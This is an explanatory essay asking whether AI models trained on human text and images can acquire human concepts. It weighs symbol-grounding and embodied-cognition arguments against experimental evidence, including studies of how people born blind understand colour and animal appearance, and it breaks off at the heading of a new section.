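# Human Data, Embodiment and the Concepts of Artificial Minds

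## What is the dispute, and what would settle it?

Concepts are the representations a mind uses to sort things and reason about them. Researchers in cognitive science, philosophy and artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether an artificial system can acquire human concepts from text and images. Some think the text and images people have produced already contain human abstractions, so a system trained on them acquires those abstractions and can build on them. Others think concepts grow out of sensing and acting, so a system with little or no body will have less rich concepts and a lower limit on what it can achieve.

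A gardener learns the concept "flower" by smelling roses, handling stems and seeing what a late frost does, and also by talking to other gardeners and reading seed catalogues. A language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, can learn it from text alone, where the word often appears near "petal", "bouquet", "pollen" and "funeral". Both may be able to state that a tulip is a flower, needs water and makes a reasonable present. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) use the same example in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They observe that a sentence like "this flower smells joyous" can teach a reader that flowers are pleasant, but that the scent itself and the silky feel of a petal may be much harder to learn that way.

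### The basic terms

A concept, such as "flower", "debt" or "prime number", is a mental or internal representation that groups things and supports inference about them. An abstraction is a concept that keeps what many cases share and leaves out the rest (the word also means the act of forming one). "Flower" leaves out colour and season, while "debt" leaves out nearly everything that anyone could see or touch.

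The philosopher Nicholas Shea defines the term more narrowly in his encyclopedia entry *Concepts* (2024), as a recombinable element of deliberate conscious thought. That definition would exclude any system without conscious thoughts, regardless of what it can do, so a broader one suits a debate about machines. But Shea's distinction between a concept and a conception is necessary for the debate. A concept refers to something in the world, and a conception is the information a thinker stores about it. Someone who believes that arthritis can occur in muscles still has a concept that refers to the disease of the joints, and differs from a doctor only in conception. In the same way, the gardener and the model might share the concept "flower" while storing very different information about flowers.

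They share it only if the model's internal states are about flowers at all. The problem of grounding is how a symbol or internal state connects to the things it is about. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) separates five kinds of grounding (sensorimotor, relational, communicative, epistemic and referential) and argues that the referential kind, which connects a representation to the world itself, underlies the other four. On this argument, a camera alone does not solve the problem, because linking a model's representation of the word "rose" to its representation of a picture of a rose doesn't explain how either came to be about roses.

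Embodiment means having a body whose senses, movements and internal states take part in learning and thought. It comes in degrees. A model that reads only text has almost none. A multimodal model, which also learns from images, sound or video, has something like a sense or two. A robot that picks things up has more, and a person, who also gets hungry and tired, has more still. Most AI systems have low embodiment, meaning they have few senses, little physical action and no bodily needs.

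### How developers make a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build a current model. The first is pre-training, in which the network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio. With text, the network receives the start of a passage and predicts what follows by giving a probability to each possible next piece. When it gets the answer wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between its artificial neurons so that the right piece becomes more probable. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers do not specify the features that the network ends up using. In a network for images, the early layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces.

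In post-training, the next stage, developers may continue training on a narrower set of examples. They also use reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and reward instead of by copying examples. Sometimes the reward reflects what human judges prefer. In mathematics and programming, it can come from checking that the answer is correct, which can reward a solution that no person has ever written down.

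Models are trained on different mixtures of data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text (words or fragments of words) and more than a billion images, but no video or audio. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemma 4 family lists text, images, video and audio. Both companies also use synthetic data, which other models generate, but neither gives its share of the total. "Human data" therefore describes the training data of these models only approximately.

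Inside a model, words become vectors. A vector is a list of numbers, and a list of numbers fixes a point in a space, just as two numbers fix a point on a map. Lake and Murphy (2021), in *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines*, describe how this works in CBOW, an early and very simple system that learns by filling gaps. Suppose the sentence is "She put the ___ in a vase." CBOW averages the vectors of the surrounding words into a single vector, *c*. It then scores every candidate word by multiplying its vector *w* with *c* entry by entry and adding up the results (the dot product, *w·c*), and converts the scores into probabilities:

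P(*w* | context) = e^(*w·c*) / Σ e^(*w′·c*)

The sum is over all candidate words *w′*. Training adjusts the vectors so that words that actually fill such gaps get high probabilities. "Tulip" and "daffodil" fill many of the same gaps, so their vectors end up close together, though nobody has told the system that either is a flower.

CBOW gives each word one fixed point and ignores word order. The transformer, the design behind most current models, moves a word's point according to the words around it. In Lake and Murphy's example, "bank" should shift towards rivers and away from money when somebody is swimming to the bank. Whole sentences, and the situations they describe, get positions in a similar way.

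### Three claims

People on both sides tend to argue about three claims at once.

The inheritance claim is that models trained on human data acquire human abstractions. People sorted the world into flowers and weeds, debts and gifts, before they wrote about it, and a system that learns to predict their writing picks up much of the sorting. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) accepts a guarded version of this claim, in which the training text encodes the products of human sensing and social life, and a model exploits this grounding without having any of its own. If so, a model should do well on subjects that people have written about plentifully and consistently, and less well on others.

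The cap claim is that low embodiment sets an upper limit, an embodiment cap, on the concepts a system can form. It usually rests on theories that thought reuses the machinery of perception and movement. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026), a lawyer, includes symbol grounding among twenty-three constraints on general intelligence and concludes that larger models and more data cannot be enough by themselves. Bakshi's standard of proof is more useful than the list. A constraint counts only if any general intelligence would have to meet it, and humans, our only example, may just happen to meet it. Many arguments from human bodies to machine limits don't show that the constraint applies to every general intelligence. A cap also need not be permanent. Li Ping, one of Xu's co-authors, suggests in Hong Kong Polytechnic University's *Research indicates sensory and motor inputs enhance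 large language models* that models with humanoid robot bodies may come to represent a rose just as people do.

The beyond-human claim is that an artificial system could form machine-unique concepts, meaning concepts that the system uses and that people did not have.

Any of these could be true while the others are false. A model might inherit every concept in the library and never add one. A system that learned a game only by playing against itself would inherit nothing from human games, but might still form an idea that no player had had. A limit on concepts of touch and grip might not affect number theory, unless mathematical concepts also depend on the body, as some theorists believe. So the same system might lack a gardener's feel for a stem about to snap, have an adult's grasp of debt, and use a mathematical concept new to everyone.

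A concept can differ from a human one without being inferior. Shea notes that the distinction between cutting and breaking, which seems obvious to English speakers, is not universal across cultures, yet nobody concludes that people who divide such events differently have a lower ceiling. A reasonable standard for ranking concepts is whether they are human-grade abstractions, meaning that they support the same range of inference, transfer and explanation as the concepts of competent adults, whether or not they are built the same way. By this standard, a model's concept of "flower" falls short if it leads to worse conclusions about flowers, not merely because the model has never smelled one. Some conclusions may need the smell, such as whether a bouquet is past its best, and in those cases the difference is also a deficit.

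### What would count as evidence

Similarity to human concepts bears most directly on inheritance. Researchers often measure representational similarity, the degree to which two minds or models place the same items close together or far apart. Comparing items on one property at a time can mislead. Xu and colleagues point out that pasta and roses may both score high for smell, yet people consider pasta more like noodles. Researchers can avoid this problem by combining the properties and comparing the whole pattern of distances.

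In a simplified example with invented numbers, a person and a model rate three words for smell and taste on a scale from 0 to 5. The person gives pasta 4 for smell and 5 for taste, noodles 3 and 5, and roses 5 and 0. The model gives pasta 4 and 3, noodles 2 and 3, and roses 4 and 2. Each pair of ratings is a point on a plane, and Pythagoras's theorem gives the distances between points. For the person, pasta and roses are √((4 − 5)² + (5 − 0)²) ≈ 5.1 apart.

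The person's distances:

| | Pasta | Noodles | Roses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta | 0 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| Noodles | 1.0 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Roses | 5.1 | 5.4 | 0 |

The model's distances:

| | Pasta | Noodles | Roses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Noodles | 2.0 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Roses | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0 |

The next step is to rank the three pairs from nearest to farthest. The person's order is pasta–noodles, pasta–roses, noodles–roses, and the model's order swaps the first two. Spearman's rank correlation measures the agreement as 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of pairs and *d* is the difference between a pair's two ranks. The differences are 1, 1 and 0, so the result is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Identical orders would give 1 and opposite orders −1. Only the order matters, so a model whose distances were all half the person's would still score 1.

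Xu and colleagues applied the method to ratings of words from a pool of about 4,442. They compared ratings separately for six senses, for actions with five parts of the body, and for seven other properties such as pleasantness and size. Agreement was weakest for the bodily actions. Results also depend on what the experimenter asks for. Xu's team collected ratings, while *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which participants produce properties of a concept themselves, and found a large gap between people and 21 models on abstract concepts.

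High similarity therefore supports the inheritance claim. Low similarity alone does not establish a cap, because one would also have to show that the difference impairs the system in some way and that more data of the same kind would not remove the difference.

How well a model uses a concept in new situations is a better test of what it lacks. Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding* reported in early 2024 that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell regards doing the right thing in a new situation as the core of understanding. In one puzzle that Mitchell and Martha Lewis gave to people and to models, abcd becomes abce, and the solver must say what ijkl becomes. Nearly everyone says ijkm. Then the experimenter changes the alphabet, for instance by swapping b and u, so that b now follows t. A solver with a general concept of "next in order" turns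 qrst into qrsb, while one that relies on the familiar sequence writes qrsu. People coped well with the changed alphabets, and the GPT models of the time did markedly worse. That result is too old to be a guide to present systems, but the design is still sound because a remembered answer does not help. This matters because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns, developers sometimes train models on questions later used to test them.

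Lake and Murphy offer a broader set of tests. Someone who knows what a word means can use it to describe a scene, choose it to serve a goal, follow an instruction that contains it, understand it in a new combination ("apartment dog"), and revise a belief when told something new. A system that could do all this with "knife", without ever having held one, would be evidence against a cap on that concept. It would be evidence for a cap if the system kept failing at tasks about handling knives, and only at those, however much text it had read.

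The beyond-human claim needs evidence of invention, which is the hardest kind to get. An investigator has to show that the system really uses the concept and that no person had it before. Shea describes an older puzzle about whether any learner can invent a concept. If learning only rearranges concepts the learner already has, it can never widen the range of things the learner can think. Philosophers have replied that a learner can introduce a new representation whose content is also new, and the psychologist Susan Carey has given a detailed account of how children do this when they acquire the concept of natural number. Machines might be able to do it too, but someone has to find cases where they have.

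In mathematics, the search for such cases depends on theory building, which means creating new concepts and frameworks that explain why results hold, rather than proving results with existing ones. A machine could prove a famous conjecture using only textbook concepts, so a proof is evidence of a machine-unique concept only if some step depends on a concept that mathematicians did not have. The evidence is stronger if that concept is then useful on other problems.

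## Why might forming concepts require a body?

The cap claim depends on the claim that human concepts need a body. Defenders of that second claim mean different things by it, and what follows for machines depends on which version is true.

The strongest version, the constitution claim, is that the body is part of the concept. Thinking of a rose would then partly consist of re-running the experience of seeing and smelling roses, so a system with nothing like eyes or a nose could not have the concept, however it was trained. The acquisition claim is that a learner needs a body to get the concept, but the body is not part of it, just as a kiln is needed to make a fired pot but is not part of the pot. The shaping claim is only that bodies influence which concepts people form and how they picture them, so a different kind of learner might reach the same concepts by another route.

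The constitution and acquisition claims both imply limits on the concepts a machine can have, but the limits differ. If the body is part of the concept, as the constitution claim holds, a system must keep its body to keep the concept. If a system needs a body only to learn the concept, as the acquisition claim holds, engineers could train a robot and copy its network into a computer with no sensors, and the copy would have the concept too. The shaping claim predicts that human and machine concepts will differ, but it doesn't limit the concepts a machine can have.

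### Symbols defined by other symbols

The psychologist Stevan Harnad named the problem of grounding. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he imagines someone who has to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The learner looks up one string of characters, finds more strings, looks those up, and never learns what any of them means. Codebreakers have deciphered ancient scripts from a similar starting point, but they already had a first language and some idea of what people write about. In Harnad's harder version, the learner has no first language.

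Harnad was criticizing symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate tokens by explicit rules based only on the tokens' shapes. People can interpret the tokens as standing for horses or debts, but that interpretation is in their heads, as it is when they read a book. Adding tokens and rules only links symbols to more symbols, as a dictionary does, so at least some symbols must get their meaning from something that is not a symbol. In a footnote, Harnad adds that access to everything ever written in Chinese would not help either.

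In Harnad's proposed remedy, a person who looks at a horse first forms an internal copy of the shape it casts on the retina. Such copies are enough to tell two horses apart, but they blend into one another and into copies of donkeys, so they are not enough to identify an animal as a horse. That also requires a detector that keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from anything they might be confused with. Harnad thought a neural network could learn such a detector from labelled examples. Someone with detectors for "horse" and "stripes" could then learn what "zebra" means from the description "horse with stripes", and recognise the first zebra they saw.

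With the zebra example, Harnad concedes a lot to the inheritance claim. He accepts that descriptions can pass on any number of concepts, as long as their words ultimately lead back to words that have their own detectors. He rules out only a learner that has nothing but descriptions.

It is less clear that this limits ability. Harnad did not count neural networks as symbol systems, and a language model is a neural network, though its input may be only words. More importantly, Harnad says that grounding is a problem for theories of the mind, not for AI in general. If ungrounded symbols can produce all the performance an engineer wants, the engineer has no reason to require that they also have meaning of their own. Harnad suspected that grounding might improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision. A system could therefore fail Harnad's test for meaning and still have human-grade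 abstractions, because the standard for those is inference, transfer and explanation.

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a version of the argument to text-trained systems in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well until the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how it works out. The octopus can send back praise, but it cannot build the catapult, because it has never connected "coconut" or "rope" with any object. Later, the islander faces an angry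 bear with only a few sticks and asks for advice, which the octopus cannot give.

The story relies on Bender and Koller's definition of meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which is usually about something outside language. They conclude that a system that receives only forms has no way to learn what speakers intend to communicate with them.

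The story combines two claims, that the octopus means nothing by its signals and that the islander will eventually find this out. Whether the islander finds out depends on how much the octopus has overheard. Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2, a small model by present standards, and got useless replies. Current models give sensible advice because they have trained on many accounts of bears and of people who escaped them, so the message no longer works as a test of performance. This doesn't affect the claim about meaning, which follows from Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. Critics have to dispute that reasoning, for instance by arguing that text alone can supply reference. The argument also doesn't require a body in any strong sense, since Bender and Koller allow that a system might learn meaning from text combined with something outside it, such as pictures.

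### Concepts as re-enacted perception

Harnad kept symbols and tied them to perception, but the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou thought perception could also serve the function of symbols. In *Perceptual symbol systems* (1999), he argues that thinking about something partly reactivates the brain states produced by perceiving it.

When a person looks at a car and attends to one aspect of it, such as the shape of a wheel, the brain stores a record of the neurons that were active for that aspect. The person then walks round the car, looks under the bonnet, presses the pedal and hears the engine. The brain stores records of these experiences too, and links the records according to where and when they arose. After many cars, the linked records form what Barsalou calls a simulator, a mechanism that can produce any number of partial re-enactments, or simulations, such as a car seen from behind or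 a car idling at the kerb. These simulations need not be conscious pictures. For Barsalou, the simulator is the concept of a car, and a thing counts as a car if the simulator can produce a good enough simulation of it.

This is a clear form of the constitution claim, and Barsalou explains why a thinker's physical make-up matters to it. Printing the word "cup" at an angle does not change what the word represents, but if the brain rotates a perceptual record of a cup, the record then represents a tipped cup. Since the form of a perceptual record carries part of its meaning, thinkers with different senses will have records with different meanings. Barsalou concludes that a computer could have perceptual symbols of a sort, by storing and re-running the states of its own input devices, but not a human conceptual system.

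That conclusion implies a cap only if the different concepts are also worse, and one of Barsalou's own examples suggests they need not be. People with normal colour vision differ slightly in how they see yellow, so on this theory they have slightly different concepts of it, each suited to that person's eyes. Those differences don't stop any of them from finding the bananas in a shop.

The best evidence in Barsalou's paper comes from brain damage. Damage to visual areas tends to impair knowledge of things people know mainly by sight, such as birds, while damage to areas for movement and touch tends to impair knowledge of tools. This is better evidence than brain scans showing the same areas active, because it indicates what happens when those areas stop working.

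Language models weaken another of Barsalou's arguments. He objected that in a non-perceptual system, the similarities between symbols have nothing to do with the similarities between things. For example, the printed words "blue" and "green" are no more alike than "blue" and "red". But the vectors inside a language model are not arbitrary in the same way, since training puts "tulip" near "daffodil". Symbols that look nothing like flowers can still be arranged much as people would arrange the flowers by similarity.

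### From containers to sets

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson used metaphor to explain how people get from concepts of things they can see and touch, such as cars and cups, to concepts such as debts and numbers. Their paper *The Metaphorical Structure of the Human Conceptual System* (1980) describes metaphorical concepts as ones that people understand partly in terms of other concepts. For example, English speakers treat more as up, so they say that prices rise and attendance falls. Lakoff and Johnson hold that such metaphors are part of how people think, not only how they talk.

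Lakoff later applied the idea to mathematics with the psychologist Rafael Núñez. *Where Mathematics Comes From* (Lakoff and Núñez, 2000) argues that people build mathematical ideas out of everyday bodily experience, mostly without noticing. Its chapter *A Brief Introduction to the Cognitive Science of the Embodied Mind* explains this process, whose basic parts are image schemas, simple spatial patterns used in both perception and reasoning. The English word "on", as in "the book is on the desk", combines three of them: the book is above the desk, touches it and is supported by it. German uses *auf* for a thing on a table and *an* for a thing on a wall, where neither is above the other. Conceptual metaphors then apply the logic of these patterns to subjects that are not spatial. Many of these metaphors begin in childhood, when two experiences regularly occur together. For example, a child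 feels warmth and affection at the same time, and as an adult speaks of a warm welcome or an icy stare.

Their derivation of the logic of categories begins with the Container schema, which has an inside, a boundary and an outside. Anyone can see without a proof that if a small jar A is inside a large jar B, a seed in A is also in B, and a seed outside B is also outside A.

The next step is the metaphor that categories are containers. It matches a bounded region to a category, an object inside the region to a member, and a region inside another region to a subcategory. Each spatial fact then turns into a rule of reasoning:

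| With containers | With categories | In set notation |
|---|---|---|
| An object is either in A or out of it | A thing is either a tulip or not a tulip | *x* ∈ A or *x* ∉ A |
| A is in B and X is in A, so X is in B | Tulips are flowers and this is a tulip, so it is a flower | A ⊆ B and *x* ∈ A, so *x* ∈ B |
| A is in B and Y is outside B, so Y is outside A | Tulips are flowers and this is not a flower, so it is not a tulip | A ⊆ B and *y* ∉ B, so *y* ∉ A |
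| A is in B and B is in C, so A is in C | Tulips are flowers and flowers are plants, so tulips are plants | A ⊆ B and B ⊆ C, so A ⊆ C |
| The space where A and B overlap | Things that are both red and flowers | A ∩ B |
| All the space inside A or B | Things that are red or flowers or both | A ∪ B |

The result is an everyday version of the algebra of sets, which would explain why the overlapping circles of a Venn diagram look so natural. Lakoff and Núñez conclude that people derive abstract logic from spatial logic, the reverse of the order one would expect from formal logic.

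The derivation is persuasive about how people start learning the subject, but less so about what keeps their reasoning correct afterwards. Ordinary jars do not overlap as sets can, so Lakoff and Núñez have to say that containers in the mind can do what physical ones usually cannot. The picture fails altogether for sets whose members are sets. Let A be the set whose only member is the number 1, and let B be the set whose only member is A. Then 1 is in A and A is in B, but 1 is not in B. A seed in a jar inside a larger jar is also in the larger jar, so a student who reasons from jars will get this wrong. In a contribution to the website Edge, Lakoff notes another exception, non-well-founded set theory, which needs a different metaphor. That theory allows a set to be a member of itself, and no jar can be inside itself. In such cases mathematicians rely on the axioms and look for a picture that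 fits them.

If the axioms can take precedence over the picture, the picture seems to shape mathematical concepts or help people acquire them, but not to be the whole of the concept. Lakoff and Núñez would disagree. They hold that people have to understand axioms too, and that higher mathematics is abstract largely because of metaphors built on one another over centuries. They also admit that they cannot offer as wide a range of evidence for mathematical metaphors as linguists had gathered for everyday ones, because nobody had studied mathematical metaphors before.

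Their preface describes a "romance" of mathematics, which ends with the inference that reason is a form of mathematical logic, that logic is disembodied, and that machines can therefore think in principle. They reject every part of it. But even if this argument's premises are false, machines might still be able to think. Some of their own evidence even supports the idea that machines can think. They rely on a computer model by Terry Regier, which learned words for spatial relations in several languages, and on one by Srini Narayanan, in which the same control structure can either direct a movement or draw an inference about how an event unfolds. Both programs used structures that evolved for seeing and moving, but neither had a body.

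Harnad's work and that of Lakoff and Johnson address different questions, though Bakshi cites them as separate traditions that converge on a single requirement for general intelligence. Harnad asks what connects the word "jar" to jars, and Lakoff and his co-authors ask where people get the patterns they reason with. A program might reason perfectly about containment with no connection to any jar, and a robot might reliably pick out jars without being able to draw any inference about sets.

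### The problem of abstract words

Nobody can see or handle democracy, an odd number or an electron. Critics pointed out early on that most experiments supporting embodied concepts used concrete words. If perception is part of the concept "hammer" but not of "odd number", lacking a body would limit an artificial mind's concept of a hammer but not its understanding of arithmetic.

Defenders of embodied concepts disagree about how to reply. Lakoff and Johnson rely on metaphor, but Barsalou thinks metaphor is not enough. Someone who knew only that anger is like hot liquid bursting out of a container would not know what anger is. Nobody can map the liquid onto a concept of anger that has no content to begin with. People know anger directly, from having their plans blocked, feeling the emotion and wanting to hit back.

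Barsalou proposes instead that abstract concepts are about sequences of events, including events in the mind. His main example is the everyday concept of truth. Someone says that there is a balloon above a cloud, and the listener imagines it, then looks out of the window and compares the scene with what they imagined. If the two match, the statement is true; otherwise it is false. After many such comparisons, the listener can simulate the experience of a successful match, which Barsalou takes to be the concept of truth. He explains "or" similarly. A person remembers an animal between a tree and a barn but not which animal it was, so they imagine a horse there, then a cow, and say that it was a horse or a cow.

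In both examples, much of the content comes from the thinker's own mental activity. Barsalou says that senses directed at the outside world could never supply abstract concepts by themselves. If he is right, a camera alone would not give a language model the concept of truth. The model would also need some way of registering its own expectations and how they turned out. His theory might help explain why *The Grounding Gap* found people and models far apart on abstract concepts, even though a purely verbal learner might have been expected to do well on them.

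Barsalou acknowledges that showing a perceptual system *could* represent truth does not show that people represent it that way. His evidence was a pilot study with Karen Olseth Solomon, in which people mentioned events and mental states more often when describing concepts such as truth and magic than when describing cars and watermelons.

Barsalou also leaves out the formal senses of "true" and "or". He suggests instead that students of formal logic learn to simulate the written symbols and the moves their teacher made with them. This weakens the case for a cap on text-trained systems in formal reasoning, where one might expect a cap to matter least. If formal reasoning requires only the ability to perceive symbols and practice in manipulating them, a text-trained system has the ability it needs. But Barsalou adds that mathematicians often find their results through visual simulation before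 they prove them, so a system that could only check proofs might still be missing something.

### Does movement belong to understanding?

When people hear "kick" or look at a hammer, areas of the brain that control movement often become active. Supporters of the constitution claim take this as a sign that the activity is part of understanding the word. In a widely cited 2008 paper, Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza argue that it could equally well come afterwards. When Pavlov's dogs heard a bell, their brains recognised the sound, and activity then spread to the glands that made them salivate. Salivating was not part of recognising the bell. Similarly, a person might understand "kick" using a system that has nothing to do with legs, and activity might then spread to the areas that control them.

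Mahon and Caramazza also point to patients who can no longer use familiar objects properly after brain damage but can still name them. If the movements for using an object were part of its concept, losing them should damage the concept too. Mahon and Caramazza still give the body a role. They propose that concepts have an abstract core, which sensory and motor information enriches and connects to particular situations. On this view, a mind without that information would still have concepts, but they would be rather isolated.

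Barsalou had answered a similar objection, about patients who seem to perceive normally but have lost the associated concepts. He says closer testing sometimes finds damage to both perception and concepts. He adds that the brain may have one store of knowledge that can be activated in two ways, from the senses and from memory, and that an injury may block only one. This is a fair reply, but it makes the constitution claim harder to test, since an injury that spares one ability and destroys the other would no longer count against it.

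Barsalou had complained of this same fault in his opponents. He argued that non-perceptual theories can explain any result after the event, while perceptual theories predict results in advance and deserve more credit when the predictions come true. One of the best-known predictions of this kind was the action-sentence compatibility effect, which Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported in 2002. Participants judged whether sentences made sense and answered by moving a hand towards the body or away from it. Some sentences described a movement towards the reader, such as "Art gave you the pen", and others a movement away. People answered faster when their hand moved in the same direction as the movement in the sentence, as one would expect if understanding a sentence means partly simulating the movement it describes.

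In 2022, Richard Morey and colleagues published a replication in which eighteen laboratories ran one version of the experiment to a preregistered plan. Glenberg and Kaschak themselves took part. None of the laboratories found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate of its size was essentially zero.

By Barsalou's own rule, the perceptual theories should lose some of the support they had gained, though this result does not refute them. The study tested only one version of one effect, and simulation might occur without changing how fast a hand moves. The evidence from brain damage is also unaffected. But the effect had been among the most direct signs that the body takes part in understanding ordinary sentences, and the constitution claim is weaker without it. People born blind or without limbs provide a different kind of test, because they never had the experience that, according to the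 theory, makes up their concepts.

### Language as a second source of concepts

Researchers still disagree about how much of the thesis survives. Mahon, in *What is embodied about cognition?* (2015), argues that either the dispute is largely settled in favour of concepts in a non-perceptual format, or the two sides no longer hold clearly different theories. Embodied cognition has nevertheless grown from a fringe movement into one that reaches every area of cognitive science, from perception to social cognition, according to the November 2026 revision of *Embodied Cognition* (Dove, 2021), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject. The entry also notes that the movement makes many claims, some of them incompatible, and that critics accuse it of treating the body as a constituent of thought when it is merely a cause. Supporters have answers to this and the other standard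 criticisms, but the entry reports no consensus.

Even if the body is merely a cause of concepts and not a part of them, lacking one could still cap the concepts a system can form. A cause that nothing can replace would limit the system as firmly as a missing part. The critics could therefore be right about constitution without refuting the claim that acquiring concepts requires a body. Whether there is a cap then depends on whether something else can do what the body does.

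The philosopher Guy Dove argues that people store information both in perceptual form and in the associations and inferences that connect words. In his theory, this verbal store extends what people can think about and helps explain how they abstract and generalise. Part of the evidence concerns imageability, which is how readily a word calls up a mental picture, as "tulip" does easily and "verdict" hardly at all. People generally recognise and remember words like "tulip" more easily, and brain damage can affect one kind of word more than the other. Both findings make sense if "tulip" has perceptual and verbal support while "verdict" relies mostly on verbal support.

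Dove's view is a compromise, which makes it hard to set a simple limit on the concepts a text-trained system could have. It accepts that perception contributes to concepts such as "tulip", which such a system would then have in a reduced form. But the system also learns an enormous number of connections among words, and on Dove's account those connections carry much of the content of "verdict", "debt" and "odd number". However, Dove's evidence comes from people, who have bodies as well as language. Knowledge of how words connect might extend an embodied mind but not amount to much on its own. Harnad would say that it could not, because words must eventually lead back to the things they refer to, such as actual horses.

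## Do people who lack a sense or a limb lack the matching concepts?

In the seventeenth century, John Locke argued that no explanation could make a person born blind understand light or colour. He thought such a person might learn to say that marigolds are yellow, but believe that "yellow" meant the feel of the petals. The neuroscientist Marina Bedny says in the National Eye Institute's *Blind people can't see color* (2021) that this intuition is still common. Many people expect that a blind person can memorise that tomatoes are red, but can't understand colour in any depth.

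Locke's claim is the closest thing to an embodiment cap that researchers can test on people. Someone born blind has hearing, touch and a lifetime of conversation. If these can't supply the concept "yellow", a large body of text probably can't either. If they can, then language, or reasoning from language, can teach much of what people normally learn through at least one sense.

In 1985 the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman published a study of a blind child called Kelli that counted against Locke. At four, Kelli knew that physical things have colours but ideas do not, and that people can detect colours only with their eyes. She also knew that milk is white and grass is green. When an adult told her to look up, she raised her hands, whereas sighted children wearing blindfolds turned their faces upwards. So she had worked out that "look" means something different for sighted people,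 and applied the word in her own case to exploring with her hands.

### What blind adults know about animals

Kelli was one child, and "grass is green" is the sort of fact Locke thought a blind person could memorise. Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University has since tested blind adults in more detail. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 people born blind with 20 sighted people in the laboratory and another 35 sighted people online. The researchers chose animals because each kind has a typical size, shape, texture and colour that stay the same over time. Most of the blind participants had probably never touched an elephant or a rhinoceros.

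In the main task, participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers recorded 1 if a participant put both in the same pile and 0 if not. They averaged these scores within each group and compared the groups using rank correlation, where 1 means the groups' averages rank the pairs in the same order.

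They also measured how uniformly sighted people described their piles. If a group uses *N* words in all, and a particular word occurs *n* times, the chance that two words picked at random will match is

D = Σ *n*(*n* − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1))

where the sum is over the different words. For example, if eight people call the flamingo's pile "pink" and two call it "red", D is (8 × 7 + 2 × 1) / (10 × 9), or about 0.64.

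| | Uniformity of sighted people's descriptions (D) | Blind group's average with sighted group's | Typical sighted person with sighted group | Typical blind person with sighted group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 |

Blind people did best on shape, which sighted people described at length and in different ways, and worst on colour, which is the easiest of the three to put into words. If blind people learned about appearance by remembering what sighted people tell them, they should have done best on colour.

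Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. Their participants' answers fit this explanation. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich has the most different shape, 65 per cent of sighted participants chose the parrot, but 63 per cent of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird. Half the blind participants thought that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. And 55 per cent said that sharks have scales, as fish generally do, while most sighted participants said skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily, so blind participants were right more often than sighted ones on this question.

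A person who reasons like this has a concept of "hippo" that supports inference and explanation, which is most of what the standard for human-grade abstractions requires. The concept is still less detailed than a sighted person's. Blind and sighted participants both knew that elephants are larger than cows, but only the sighted participants consistently judged bears to be larger than cows.

### Is the gap in the senses or in the words?

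Another possible explanation for the colour result, and one that matters for machines, is that blind people do learn from descriptions but sighted people seldom describe the obvious. Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles for the same 30 animals. For 23 of them, the colour mentioned most often was not the animal's usual one. People say "white elephant" much more often than "grey elephant". Only a quarter of the colour descriptions gave the typical colour.

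This weakens the case against learning from description, because a listener cannot remember facts that nobody states. It also suggests that some of the gap in colour knowledge comes from what people talk about. A different or larger body of text might fill that part of the gap without sight.

Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan, in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, tested how much information about appearance word patterns contain. They used simple word-prediction systems of the same family as CBOW and measured, for example, whether the vector for "shark" lay closer to "skin" or to "feathers". The systems matched animals with scales, skin, fur or feathers well above chance. The similarities between the animals' vectors also correlated with people's judgments of shape, texture and colour, with colour the least well represented. The systems' groupings of animals partly reproduced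 the biological family tree. Blind people could therefore have learned from language both what kind of animal a hippo is and what mammals tend to look like.

In their reply, *Inference is key to learning appearance from language*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) accepted that language is probably a key source of knowledge about appearance, but pointed out that blind and sighted people agreed with each other more than either group agreed with the systems. The systems also made mistakes that no person makes, such as giving goldfish feathers. Similarly, for verbs such as "twinkle" and "sparkle", blind and sighted people's judgments correlated with each other at 0.90, while the systems' judgments correlated with theirs at about 0.6.

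We can infer little about what current models can do from systems this simple, so the goldfish with feathers is weak evidence for a cap. But both sides of the exchange think that language carries a good deal of visual knowledge, which narrows their disagreement to whether a learner can simply absorb it or has to work it out.

### Explaining colour without seeing it

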